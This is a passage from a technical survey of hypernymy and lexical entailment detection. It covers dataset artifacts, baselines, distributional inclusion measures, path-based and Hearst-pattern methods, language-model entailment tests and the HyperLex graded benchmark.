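When the negative examples are reversed pairs and pairs of names, logistic regression only has to tell names from categories, which it can do one word at a time. When every pair is a name followed by a category, its additive score doesn't help, and it does worse than a baseline that accepts every pair. The neural network can compare the two words, but it seems to compare mostly their topics. For example, it can reject (Mumbai, statesman) because Mumbai is a place. When the wrong category comes from the same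 broad class as the right one, the network beats the baseline by only three points.

### What the false pairs give away

Hypernymy datasets differ in the same way. If "animal" is the y of 20 true pairs and no false ones, a rule that accepts every pair ending in "animal" gets all 20 right. If the dataset also has 20 crossed pairs ending in "animal", no rule that looks only at y can get more than 20 of the 40 right.

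BLESS is close to the first situation. Its hypernym pairs use each category word about nine times on average, and its false pairs mostly end in other words. BLESS also lacks some useful false pairs. Baroni and Lenci started from 200 specific nouns, so the part-whole pairs name the parts of things like goldfish, and none has "animal" or "vehicle" as the whole. A classifier therefore never has to learn that an eye is part of an animal but not a type of animal.

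The false pairs in the Baroni set are reversed or shuffled true pairs, so they reuse the category words, which makes y alone a poor guide. Under the lexical split, a classifier given only y had an F1 of 0.663 on this set, while a linear one that used diff had 0.769. On the other four datasets that Levy and colleagues tested, y alone came within five points of the best supervised method, so x clearly helped only on the Baroni set. Levy and colleagues were right that their classifiers made little use of x, but on BLESS, at least, using it could have helped only a little.

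Merging datasets can give a classifier new cues. Santus and colleagues built the 9,600 pairs for ROOT9 from three sources, with 3,200 pairs each of hypernyms, co-hyponyms and random words. All the co-hyponym pairs are nouns from BLESS, while only 1,100 of the random pairs are nouns. A classifier could therefore separate many random pairs from co-hyponyms just by detecting verbs and adjectives. ROOT9's F1 on this distinction was 97.8%, its highest for any two relations, though the real similarity between co-hyponyms must account for much of that.

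### What a program scores by always answering yes

The share of true pairs, p, affects F1 even when a program has learned nothing. If it accepts a random share a of all pairs, its precision is p and its recall is a, so

F1 = 2pa / (p + a)

This rises with a and reaches its maximum, 2p / (1 + p), when the program accepts every pair. Tuning the threshold on a useless score to maximise F1 will therefore make the program accept nearly every pair.

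Some of the 2015 results are close to the F1 a classifier would get by always answering yes. About 30% of the Kotlerman pairs that Levy and colleagues used are true, which gives an always-yes F1 of about 0.46. Cosine scored 0.461 under the lexical split. Half of the Baroni pairs are true, which gives an always-yes F1 of 0.667, and a classifier using y alone scored 0.663. These baselines are calculated here from the whole datasets, and the lexical split slightly changes the share of true pairs. The table combines the ratios of true to false pairs that Sanchez Carmona and Riedel list for the split versions with the F1 scores that Levy and colleagues reported.

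| Test set | Accept every pair | Better linear support vector machine | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.47 | 0.367 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.19 | 0.665 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 (LEDS) | 0.66 | 0.769 | 0.788 |
| Turney and Mohammad 2014 | 0.68 | 0.696 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 (medical) | 0.14 | 0.229 | 0.231 |

Cosine beat every supervised method on two sets, Kotlerman and Baroni. The Baroni result is meaningful, but the Kotlerman result is uninformative because a program that ignored both words would have done as well. The Turney and Mohammad scores are too close to the baseline to support any conclusion.

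An F1 score near the baseline is no evidence that the classifier learned anything. It doesn't prove that the classifier labelled every pair positive, though, because many combinations of precision and recall produce the same F1.

### Six datasets tested against each other

Sanchez Carmona and Riedel avoided this problem by balancing the data and using measures other than F1. To find out how well a classifier trained on one dataset does on the others, they used six datasets whose training and test words are meant to be separate: the five from Levy and colleagues and the WordNet pairs from Weeds and colleagues. They drew 20 random samples from each training set, each with 400 pairs, half of them true, so that no dataset had an advantage in size or balance. They trained a classifier on each sample and tested it on all six test sets.

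The evaluation used accuracy and AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random true pair a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. The table compares classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset with classifiers trained on the Baroni set.

| Test set | AUC, own training set | AUC, Baroni training set | Accuracy, own training set | Accuracy, Baroni training set |
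|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| BLESS | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.642 | 0.638 |
| Kotlerman | 0.543 | 0.616 | 0.520 | 0.587 |
| Levy (medical) | 0.698 | 0.702 | 0.522 | 0.653 |
| Turney and Mohammad | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.540 | 0.608 |
| Weeds | 0.675 | 0.686 | 0.600 | 0.636 |

On three datasets, classifiers trained on the dataset's own pairs were barely more accurate than a coin toss. But accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, and Sanchez Carmona and Riedel suspect that their thresholds were poor. A rough calculation, which assumes that the scores of true and false pairs follow bell curves of equal width, supports them for the medical dataset and BLESS. With the best threshold, the medical classifiers' AUC of 0.698 would allow an accuracy of about 0.64, but they reached only 0.522. On BLESS the
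classifiers could have reached 0.77 but reached 0.642. On the Kotlerman set even the best threshold would give only 0.53, so the classifiers had learned almost nothing there.

Classifiers trained on the Baroni set had an AUC at least as high on every other dataset, except BLESS, as classifiers trained on that dataset's own training set. Most of the gains are tiny, about 0.01 or less on the medical, Turney and Mohammad, and Weeds sets, but it is still surprising that examples from another dataset work as well as examples from the one being tested. The Baroni set is also an easy test, since classifiers trained on any other set except BLESS had a higher AUC on the Baroni test pairs than on those from their own set.

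Sanchez Carmona and Riedel explain the success of the Baroni set by two properties of its pairs, which they measured in WordNet. One is the difference in generality:

g = |distance(x, root) − distance(y, root)|

The root is the top of the hierarchy, and distance is the number of links to it. The other measure is similarity, which they calculated from the two words' positions in the hierarchy. In the Baroni set, all the pairs with g = 0 are false, and true pairs are mostly more similar than false ones. This is because Baroni and colleagues made the false pairs by shuffling, which tends to give low similarity, and by reversing, which puts the general word in the wrong place. A classifier trained on this set can therefore learn to check that the words are related and that y is the more general one.

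It also fits how the kernels are computed. For all 20 Baroni samples, the best method on the validation pairs was diff with an RBF kernel, whose formula includes the similarity of x and y.

In the Turney and Mohammad set, about 10% of the true pairs have g = 0, and Sanchez Carmona and Riedel call these "spurious". That is probably unfair, because most true pairs in that set were never meant to be type-of pairs, and a coat can imply warmth wherever the two words sit in WordNet. Some of the failures to transfer between datasets may therefore come from different definitions of entailment rather than from noisy labels or weak vectors.

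To test their explanation, Sanchez Carmona and Riedel pooled all six training sets and drew new samples that imitated the Baroni set's pattern of generality and similarity. Classifiers trained on these samples had a mean accuracy of 0.651 across the six test sets, compared with 0.638 for classifiers trained on random samples from the pool. The gain ranged from zero on the Turney and Mohammad set to 0.031 on the Weeds set, and was mostly smaller than the variation between samples. Training on the random samples also gave higher mean accuracy than training on any single dataset except Baroni's (0.655). Mixing datasets therefore seems to have helped more than imitating the Baroni pattern, although the mixture also gave each classifier some pairs from the dataset it was tested on.

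### What it costs to keep test words out of training

How many pairs a lexical split discards depends on how it divides the vocabulary. If training words make up a share v and the dataset pairs words at random, the share of pairs that survives is

v² + (1 − v)²

If three quarters of the words are assigned to training, 56% of the pairs end up in the training set and 6% in the test set, so about 63% are kept, compared with half under an equal division. This is close to the milder split that Shwartz and colleagues used in *Hypernyms under Siege*. However, the test set is small, which makes scores less precise.

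Giving the validation set its own vocabulary means discarding more pairs. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan wanted about 70% of the surviving pairs for training, 25% for testing and 5% for validation. By the same reasoning, this requires splitting the vocabulary into about 54%, 32% and 14%, which should leave only 41% of the pairs. Their dataset actually shrank from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, or 40%. If the validation pairs had come from the training vocabulary, about 54% of all pairs would have survived, but tuning on them would have favoured memorisation.

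A lexical split can also prevent a model from learning useful patterns. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan trained a neural network on only the phrases connecting x and y, without the two words' vectors. Its F1 still fell from 0.761 with a random split to 0.660 with a lexical split. With the random split, the network learned specific phrases such as "X is a Y published", which indicates hypernymy when y is "magazine". With the lexical split, it learned only the general "X is a Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem". They attribute the fall to this overgeneralisation, not to memorisation.

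Removing shared words separately for each part of the test set, as Roller and Erk did, discards less data. Gupta and colleagues used 83 small groups of test pairs and kept about 90% of the training data on average, but had to train a model for every group. They also measured the effect of leaving the shared words in. The F1 of a network with two hidden layers rose by 2 points when the false pairs were reversed ones, and by 14 points, from 0.69 to 0.83, when the false pairs used wrong categories on a similar topic.

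Simple memorisation of category words can't easily explain the 14 points, because the false pairs end in categories too. The network more likely learned which names go with a familiar category, for example that "city" goes with names whose vectors resemble those of known cities. This is knowledge about x and y together, even if it doesn't transfer to new categories. The drop in score under a lexical split therefore overstates how much of a classifier's success comes from memorisation.

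Weeds and colleagues instead prevented repetition when building their dataset by using each word at most once in each position. This limits the dataset's size: from 7,613 suitable WordNet nouns they got 2,564 pairs, and the same rule would leave BLESS with at most 200 hypernym pairs, since only 200 nouns appear as x. They also wanted the words in false pairs to be as similar to each other as the words in true pairs, so that similarity alone would not be enough to tell the pairs apart. Cosine with a threshold reached only 53% on the finished set.

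A classifier can still score well on this set by judging generality alone. Half the pairs are true, a quarter are reversed and a quarter are co-hyponyms. A program that always identified the more general word, and guessed on the co-hyponyms, would be right on all the true and reversed pairs and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 87.5%. The best classifier that Weeds and colleagues tested reached 75%. The set has no crossed pairs, so a classifier never has to check that x and y belong together. Using each word once also doesn't fully prevent overlap between training and test data when a test combines datasets. Sanchez Carmona and Riedel found that at least 10% of the Weeds test pairs overlapped with the samples they drew from the other training sets.

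### Do crossed pairs in training solve the problem?

Adding crossed pairs to the training set addresses the shortcut directly. When Santus and colleagues did this with ROOT9, the model learned to reject most of the crossed pairs. Its F1 fell from 90.7% to 84%, but it may have done just as well as before on the original pairs. The cross-validation used the enlarged dataset, so the second score includes 3,200 difficult pairs that the first does not.

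ROOT9's test pairs shared words with its training pairs. A decision tree could have learned which familiar x words go with which familiar y words, so the result doesn't show that ROOT9 would reject crossed pairs made of new words.

The experiment by Vylomova and colleagues has a different gap, because they trained on reversed and crossed pairs but tested on random ones. They drew the random words in proportion to their frequency, which gave pairs such as (have, works) and (turn, took). Few of these look like hypernym pairs, and precision on hypernyms was already 0.95 before they added the reversed and crossed pairs to training. Precision therefore had almost no room to rise, and the fall in recall outweighed its small gain.

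Other relations show more clearly how the classifiers changed. For collective nouns, such as "herd" for horses, the original classifier accepted many pairs, such as (plague, rats), just because they contained an animal. Training with the added pairs raised precision from 0.43 to 0.97 but cut recall from 0.74 to 0.41. The new classifier still recognised (herd, horses) but missed (party, jays).

The classifier may have accepted fewer pairs partly because a larger share of its training pairs were false, which usually has this effect. The change added two false pairs for every true one. Vylomova and colleagues did not test the same number of random false pairs, so their results can't separate the effect of using plausible false pairs from the effect of using more false pairs.

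Gupta and colleagues come closer to a full test, because they put wrong-category pairs in both the training and test sets and kept the words in the two sets separate. In their hardest version, each true pair came with a reversed pair, a pair of names and a pair with a wrong category on a similar topic, all three false. Accepting every pair would score 0.40. Logistic regression scored 0.55, and a network with two hidden layers scored 0.63 with concat and 0.67 with diff. When the wrong categories could come from any topic, the same network scored about 0.76 with either input. A suitable classifier can evidently learn to compare the two words by training on crossed pairs, but it still has trouble when both the right and the wrong category fit the topic of x.

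## Do unsupervised measures and textual patterns find the relation?

The classifiers' failures don't show that text lacks information about entailment, because a classifier also learns any shortcuts that work on its training pairs. Two other kinds of method test the text more directly. One scores each pair with a fixed formula based on a hypothesis about hypernyms, so it needs no labelled pairs. The other uses sentences that contain both words, information that isn't stored in ordinary word vectors.

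### Three directional measures

Weeds precision is the share of x's total weight that lies in contexts where y also occurs:

WeedsPrec(x, y) = (sum of xᵢ over contexts where yᵢ > 0) / (sum of all xᵢ)

It assumes the distributional inclusion hypothesis. A second measure, invCL, also assumes that the hypernym has contexts of its own:

CL(x, y) = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ xᵢ

invCL(x, y) = √[CL(x, y) × (1 − CL(y, x))]

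The invented counts used earlier were (4, 4, 2, 0) for "dog" and (4, 2, 1, 2) for "animal". Suppose the counts for "animal" double to (8, 4, 2, 4). Then CL(dog, animal) is 10/10 and CL(animal, dog) is 10/18, so invCL(dog, animal) is √(1 × (1 − 10/18)), or about 0.67.

| Pair | Weeds precision | invCL |
|---|---|---|
| (dog, animal) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| (animal, dog) | 0.78 | 0 |
| (cat, dog) | 1.00 | 0.55 |

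Both measures get the direction right. Weeds precision also gives the co-hyponyms (cat, dog) a perfect score, while invCL ranks them below the true pair. But invCL is sensitive to frequency when computed on raw counts. With the original counts for "animal", which are smaller but have the same proportions, it gives (dog, animal) 0.39 and (animal, dog) 0.48, which reverses the direction.

SLQS measures generality instead of inclusion. It assumes that the typical contexts of a category word are uninformative because they occur with many different words. The entropy H(c) of a context c measures how widely it is spread. A context that occurs equally often with n words has an entropy of log₂ n bits. Eₓ is the median entropy of the N contexts most strongly associated with x, and

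SLQS(x, y) = 1 − Eₓ / E_y

Suppose the top contexts of "dog" occur equally often with each of 2, 4 and 8 words, and those of "animal" with each of 8, 16 and 32. The median entropies are 2 and 4 bits, so SLQS is 0.5 for (dog, animal) and −1 for the reverse. If "sofa" also has a median of 2 bits, (sofa, animal) scores 0.5 too, because the formula doesn't compare the two words' contexts.

### No measure works for every kind of false pair

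In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz and colleagues tested these measures and many variants on four datasets, with several definitions of context. For each dataset, the table shows the measure that best ranked hypernyms above all other relations, by average precision over the top 100 pairs. The second column shows roughly what a random ranking would score, calculated here from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Share of hypernym pairs | Best measure | Average precision, top 100 | Average precision, all pairs |
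|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVALution | 0.27 | invCL | 0.661 | 0.353 |
| BLESS | 0.05 | invCL | 0.540 | 0.051 |
| Lenci/Benotto | 0.39 | APSyn | 0.617 | 0.382 |
| Weeds 2014 | 0.50 | ClarkeDE | 0.911 | 0.441 |

APSyn measures the overlap between two words' strongest contexts, and ClarkeDE is CL above. Over all pairs, only the EVALution score is clearly better than chance. On BLESS, invCL puts many hypernyms near the top, but its full ranking is no better than random. Shwartz and colleagues chose the winners by their top 100 pairs, so another measure might have ranked the full datasets better.

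The measures did much better when they had to separate hypernyms from only one other relation at a time. On BLESS, the best average precision over the top 100 pairs was at least 0.995 against each of parts, co-hyponyms, attributes and events. Over all pairs, the winning measures still scored about 0.54 to 0.78, compared with roughly 0.26 to 0.33 for chance. These results don't provide a general test for hypernymy, because different false pairs require different checks. A variant of SLQS can reject co-hyponyms such as (cat, dog), because the two words are about equally general, but it can't reject (sofa, animal), whereas a similarity measure can reject (sofa, animal) but not (cat, dog).

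Some of the successes also depend on the dataset. SLQS separated hypernyms from part-whole pairs almost perfectly on BLESS, where the wholes are specific things like goldfish. On EVALution, where a whole can be as general as "animal", it ranked only 13th among the measures. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan found the same weakness on their own dataset. They sampled 50 of the pairs that SLQS wrongly accepted in each split, and part-whole pairs such as (kibbutz, Israel) made up 38% of the sample from the random split and 48% from the lexical split.

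This explains how a measure can withstand crossed pairs and still be weak. cosWeeds held up when Shwartz and colleagues added crossed pairs, most of which join unrelated words. It is the square root of the product of cosine and Weeds precision. With the counts above, it gives 0.93 for (dog, animal) and 0.97 for (cat, dog), so it mostly detects whether words are related.

### Paths between the two words

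HypeNET, the neural network that Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan built, uses the grammatical path between the two words in sentences that contain both. In "A parrot is a bird", the path goes from "parrot", the subject, up to the verb "is" and down to "bird". The network processes a pair in four steps:

1. It represents each step of a path by four vectors joined together, for the word's dictionary form, its part of speech, its grammatical role and the direction of the link. At the ends of the path, placeholders X and Y replace the two words.
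2. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns each path into a single vector.
3. The program averages the vectors of all the paths that connect x and y in Wikipedia, weighting each path by its frequency.
4. A final layer turns the average into a probability of hypernymy.

The integrated version adds the word vectors to the final layer's input, which becomes (vector of x, average path vector, vector of y).

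Turning paths into vectors lets the network treat similar phrases alike. An earlier method by Snow and colleagues used each complete path as a separate feature. "Spelt is a species of wheat" and "Fantasy is a genre of fiction" therefore shared no feature, because one path contains "species" and the other contains "genre".

| Method | Precision, random split | Recall, random split | F1, random split | Precision, lexical split | Recall, lexical split | F1, lexical split |
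|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and colleagues | 0.843 | 0.452 | 0.589 | 0.760 | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| Concat | 0.901 | 0.637 | 0.746 | 0.754 | 0.551 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.811 | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.691 | 0.632 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET, paths and word vectors | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.901 | 0.809 | 0.617 | 0.700 |

HypeNET improves on the earlier path method mainly in recall. For new words, adding word vectors raised precision by 0.118 and slightly lowered recall, so the vectors seem to have helped the network reject pairs with misleading paths.

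These scores don't reflect the main weakness of path methods, which is judging pairs that the text doesn't connect, because the dataset contains only pairs connected by at least two different paths in Wikipedia. Even within this selection, HypeNET had trouble with rare pairs. Of 50 true pairs that it missed, 80% occurred together fewer than 25 times, while the true pairs it found occurred together about 100 times on average. Its false positives were often hard cases. About 29% were reversed hypernym pairs, usually near-synonyms such as "fiction" and "story", and another 21% were synonyms.

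### Filling the gaps in Hearst patterns

Roller, Kiela and Nickel addressed the missing pairs without labelled training data. They applied about ten Hearst patterns to Wikipedia and a large collection of news text and found about 4.5 million matches. These covered 431,000 different pairs among 243,000 terms, or fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible pairs.

Their simplest score is p(x, y), the share of all matches in which x appears as a type of y. They also weighted these shares with PPMI and compressed the resulting table with SVD. The smoothed score is

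s(x, y) = uₓ · Σᵣ v_y

uₓ represents x as a hyponym, v_y represents y as a hypernym, and Σᵣ contains the r largest singular values. The formula multiplies components of x's vector by components of y's, whereas a linear classifier on concat adds a score for each word. Each word also has different vectors for its two roles, so reversing a pair changes its score. If "dog" and "cat" appear under many of the same categories, but only "cat" appears under "mammal", compression tends to give (dog, mammal) a positive score too.

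Hearst data has another problem, which is that the extracted pairs can contradict each other. Le, Roller and colleagues, in *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, found a circle in which an area is a spot, a spot is a commercial, a commercial is a promotion and a promotion is an area. Each link relies on a different meaning of a word. SVD can't prevent such circles, so Le and colleagues placed the words in hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge:

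d(u, v) = arcosh[1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))]

All points lie within a ball of radius 1. Moving outwards from radius 0 to 0.1 covers a distance of about 0.20, while moving from 0.85 to 0.95 covers 1.15. The many specific words at the bottom of a hierarchy therefore have room near the edge, and the few general words can sit near the centre.

Each word v also has a cone that opens outwards, and u counts as a type of v if it lies inside. The error for a pair is

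E(u, v) = max(0, φ − α)

where α is half the width of v's cone and φ is the angle between u and the cone's central line. Training reduces this error to zero for extracted pairs and pushes it above a margin for other pairs. Cones nest, so if "male horse" lies in the cone of "horse" and "horse" lies in that of "equine", "male horse" is an equine too. The patterns had missed that last pair, and SVD failed to recover it.

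Le and colleagues compared all these methods on the same text. The first five columns give average precision for detection, and the last gives accuracy in choosing the direction of true pairs. SHWARTZ is the HypeNET dataset, and WBLESS is a balanced set based on BLESS.

| Method | BLESS | EVALution | LEDS | SHWARTZ | WBLESS | Direction, BLESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
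| Weeds precision | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| invCL | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| SLQS | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Hearst counts | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Hearst PPMI with SVD | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

On BLESS, smoothed patterns scored four times as high as the best inclusion measure. (The inclusion scores are higher than the 0.051 above partly because this version of BLESS contains only nouns.) Patterns have an advantage over inclusion because people write "animals such as dogs" but not "cats such as dogs". Smoothing mattered as much as the patterns. It doubled accuracy on direction, probably because without it, a pair that never matched a pattern scores zero in both orders.

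Inclusion measures did as well as the patterns on LEDS, where a check for shared contexts is enough to reject most false pairs. On the SHWARTZ set, whose false pairs are all related in some way, smoothed patterns barely beat Weeds precision, and the best score was only 0.50 against a chance level of 0.2.

The hyperbolic method used 20 numbers per word, compared with 300 for the best SVD results, and was better at rebuilding parts of WordNet. Le and colleagues ranked the score of each true link between animals against the scores of false links, so a lower rank is better. For links that the patterns had missed, the average rank was 38 with the hyperbolic method and 77 with the better SVD method. For missing links that follow from two extracted ones, the average ranks were 4 and 11.

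Text therefore does contain evidence of the relation, much of it in sentences that mention both words. A linguist still has to know which phrases signal hypernymy before a program can count them. But this is general knowledge of English, not labels for particular words, so the program cannot use it to memorise that "animal" is usually a correct answer.

### When inclusion should hold

Inclusion could still hold, but only in some kinds of text. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (Lo, Lam and colleagues, 2023) shows that it depends on whether sentences describe some members of a category or all of them. If a dog barks, then an animal barks, so in sentences with "a", a hyponym's contexts also apply to its hypernym. Sentences with "every" reverse the direction, because if every mammal is furry, then every dog is furry.

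In their small example, the "a" sentences use "dog" only with "barks", but use "mammal" with "barks", "flies" and "is furry". In the "every" sentences, "dog" occurs with "barks", "is furry" and "grows", and "mammal" only with the last two. Counting each sentence once gives these scores:

| Measure | (dog, mammal), "a" | (mammal, dog), "a" | (dog, mammal), "every" | (mammal, dog), "every" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
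| Weeds precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| invCL | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The "every" sentences reverse both measures. invCL also reversed on larger artificial texts, with an AUC of 1.0 on "a" sentences generated from a tree of 153 nouns and 0.355 on "every" sentences. Shwartz and colleagues had found hints of the reversal in real text, where measures of how much the hypernym's contexts are included among the hyponym's worked well in a few comparisons.

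Even with "a" sentences, inclusion depends on what people choose to say. "A dog grows" is as true as "an animal grows", and Lo and colleagues had to leave such sentences out of the "a" text. If writers produced every true "a" sentence, "mammal" and "animal" in this example would occur in exactly the same contexts, and no measure of inclusion could show which was more general.

Lo and colleagues also tested functional distributional semantics, which represents a word as a function instead of a list of context weights. The function takes a point z that stands for a thing and returns the probability that the word is true of it. With a weight vector v and a constant b for each word, this probability rises with v · z + b. A hypernym H should be true of everything that its hyponym h is true of, so its probability should be higher at every point. If z has a length of at most 1, this holds when

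b_H − b_h − ‖v_H − v_h‖ > 0

The test is directional, because swapping the words reverses the sign of b_H − b_h but leaves the subtracted distance unchanged. It is also transitive. The standard model learned hypernymy from "a" sentences, with an AUC of 0.994 on the tree. A version with an extra training objective for universal statements learned it from "every" sentences, with an AUC of 0.983.

Neither version did as well on Wikipedia. On LEDS, the standard model had an AUC of 0.650 and the version with the extra objective 0.735, while invCL reached 0.905. On WBLESS, the figures were 0.508, 0.655 and 0.707. The extra objective helped, but Lo and colleagues applied it to every sentence, universal or not, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned to interpret quantifiers. With it, the model was better than the inclusion measures at rejecting reversed pairs and co-hyponyms, but worse at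 rejecting parts and random words. They conclude that the objective makes the model more sensitive to generality than to similarity.

### Can entailment be read off the probability of a text?

A more general theory starts from the reasons people have for saying one thing after another. After "I have two cats", a speaker is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the listener already knows it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that such habits can reveal entailment between whole sentences. They assume speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the cost of saying it, and who address a listener who never needs to hear anything twice. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

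p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x$) is the probability that it consists of x alone. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping. If x entails y, neither choice adds information, so the ratio depends only on the effort of saying y. The right side measures the same effort, because repeating y adds no information either. For example, if speakers are 100 times as likely to stop after y as to repeat it, and also 100 times as likely to stop after x as to add y, then x entails y.

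Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences in a corpus is impractical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculate that the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but its training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, because people rarely say the same thing twice in a row. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also acknowledged in an erratum that the proof has a gap, because the two sides can be nearly equal when y almost contradicts x.

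Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their score was the logarithm of the left side minus that of the right, which should be near zero for entailment and higher otherwise. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score separated entailment from other pairs better than chance, and generally did better in stronger models. But entailed sentences had higher scores, the opposite of the prediction.

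Merrill, Wu and colleagues suggest that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them. The researchers estimate that if speakers avoided redundancy, at most about 0.005% would be. Some of the real cases were repetitions for emphasis, and others were conclusions, such as when a reviewer lists what was wrong with some oysters and then calls them disappointing. The researchers think conclusions are the likelier cause of the reversal, because a correction designed for repetition did not restore the predicted direction.

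Similarity may also be part of the explanation. A sentence that shares its topic and words with x is more likely to follow x, and perhaps also more likely to be entailed by it. That can't account for every result, since the direction varied between constructions that use nearly the same words. After "All of the crops failed", the reversed test correctly favoured "Some of the crops failed" over "None of the crops failed". The original test worked better for "and" and "or". After "I saw James", the models gave relatively more probability to "I saw James and Olivia", which adds information, than to "I saw James or Olivia", which is entailed. The score therefore can't show whether a new pair is a case of entailment unless the direction is known in advance.

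## What do graded entailment benchmarks show?

Nearly all the tests so far use yes/no labels, which treat (cat, animal) and (crab, animal) as equally true. A classifier that recognises "animal" as a category can label both pairs correctly without using x. But when people rated how far each is a type of animal on a scale from 0 to 10, they gave cats 10.0 and crabs 7.27. To predict ratings like these, a program has to give different scores to pairs with the same y, so graded benchmarks might expose a classifier that ignores x. The main graded benchmark for English is HyperLex.

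### Typicality and vague membership

A rating can be below 10 even when x certainly belongs to the category. Penguins are birds, but most English speakers consider robins more typical. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied this effect, called typicality, in the 1970s. People recognise typical members of a category faster, learn them sooner and remember them better.

A rating can also be low because membership itself is unclear. For example, a bench may or may not count as a chair. Psychologists call this graded membership or vagueness, and yes/no labels don't capture either effect.

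Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, argues that they have a common cause. Osherson and Smith had argued that typicality and membership must come from different mental processes, because robins and penguins differ in typicality but are equally certain to be birds. Hampton replied that both could depend on how similar something is to a prototype, a mental summary of the category:

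typicality = t(similarity)

membership = m(similarity)

As similarity increases, t keeps rising, while m follows an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for clear non-members, rises through the borderline cases and levels off near 1. Robins and penguins both have an m near 1, but robins have a higher t. This model closely fitted data on 482 items in 17 categories, for which people had rated typicality and separately decided whether each item was a member.

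If Hampton is right, a yes/no label records which side of a threshold a word falls on and discards other differences in similarity. But entailment depends on membership, not typicality. A mayor is always a person, so "mayor" strictly entails "person", yet the HyperLex raters gave (mayor, person) only 6.67. Vulić and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions simple and did not ask raters to separate typicality from membership. A program that correctly treats every mayor as a person can therefore lose marks on HyperLex.

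### The pairs and the ratings

Vulić and colleagues took most of the pairs from a database of free associations, in which people read a word and wrote down the first word that came to mind. They used WordNet to find the relation between the words in each pair and sampled hypernyms at several distances, synonyms, antonyms, co-hyponyms and parts. They then checked the sample by hand with two other native speakers, since WordNet contains some odd entries, such as "silly" as a type of child. Finally, they reversed some hypernym pairs and recombined words at random to make unrelated pairs such as (nun, softball). The finished set has 2,616 pairs, with 2,163 noun pairs and 453 verb pairs.

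More than 600 native English speakers rated the pairs by moving a slider under questions of the form "Is X a type of Y?". They were to accept a pair if any sense of X was a type of any sense of Y. Each pair's score is the average of at least ten ratings. For example, (motorcycle, vehicle) scored 9.85, (vehicle, motorcycle) 1.09, (gate, door) 6.53 and (ear, head) 0.00.

| Relation in WordNet | Average rating, nouns | Average rating, verbs |
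|---|---|---|
| Hypernym, one link up | 7.99 | 7.49 |
| Hypernym, four or more links up | 8.62 | 5.12 |
| Synonym | 6.69 | 7.66 |
| Reversed hypernym, one link | 4.17 | 6.45 |
| Reversed hypernym, four or more links | 2.54 | 4.11 |
| Co-hyponym | 3.29 | 4.76 |
| Part | 3.14 | – |
| Antonym | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| Unrelated | 0.64 | 1.48 |

The raters usually recognised the direction. Of the hypernym pairs that appear in both orders, 94% scored higher in the true order. But the difference can be small when the words are close in meaning. For example, (disagreement, conflict) scored 8.78 and its reverse 8.67. For verbs one link apart, the average difference was only about one point.

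Raters' scores had an average pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.854, and a rater's scores correlated on average at 0.864 with the mean of the others' scores. Both figures are higher than for several well-known similarity benchmarks, where they range from about 0.61 to 0.78. Some of this agreement comes from easy comparisons, since almost anyone would rate (motorcycle, vehicle) above (ear, head). But agreement was also about 0.85 within each relation, which suggests that people share finer judgements too. These within-relation figures are rough because each person rated only 79 pairs, or about six for each of the 13 relation groups.

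### How untrained measures scored

Vulić and colleagues first tested methods that had not been trained on HyperLex ratings, including two kinds of vectors designed for asymmetric relations. Order embeddings, trained on WordNet, place general words closer to the origin, and each number in a hypernym's vector should be no larger than the matching number in its hyponym's. Gaussian embeddings represent a word as a region instead of a point, so one word's region can lie inside another's.

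They also tested Paragram+CF, a set of word vectors designed for similarity and adjusted with a paraphrase database and dictionary constraints that push antonyms apart. Its score for a pair is the cosine between the two words' vectors. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Method | All pairs | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency ratio | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.239 |
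| Weeds precision | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| invCL | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| SLQS with a similarity check | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Skip-gram, nearby words | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.289 |
| Skip-gram, grammatical contexts | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.352 |
| Order embeddings, best version | 0.191 | 0.195 | 0.120 |
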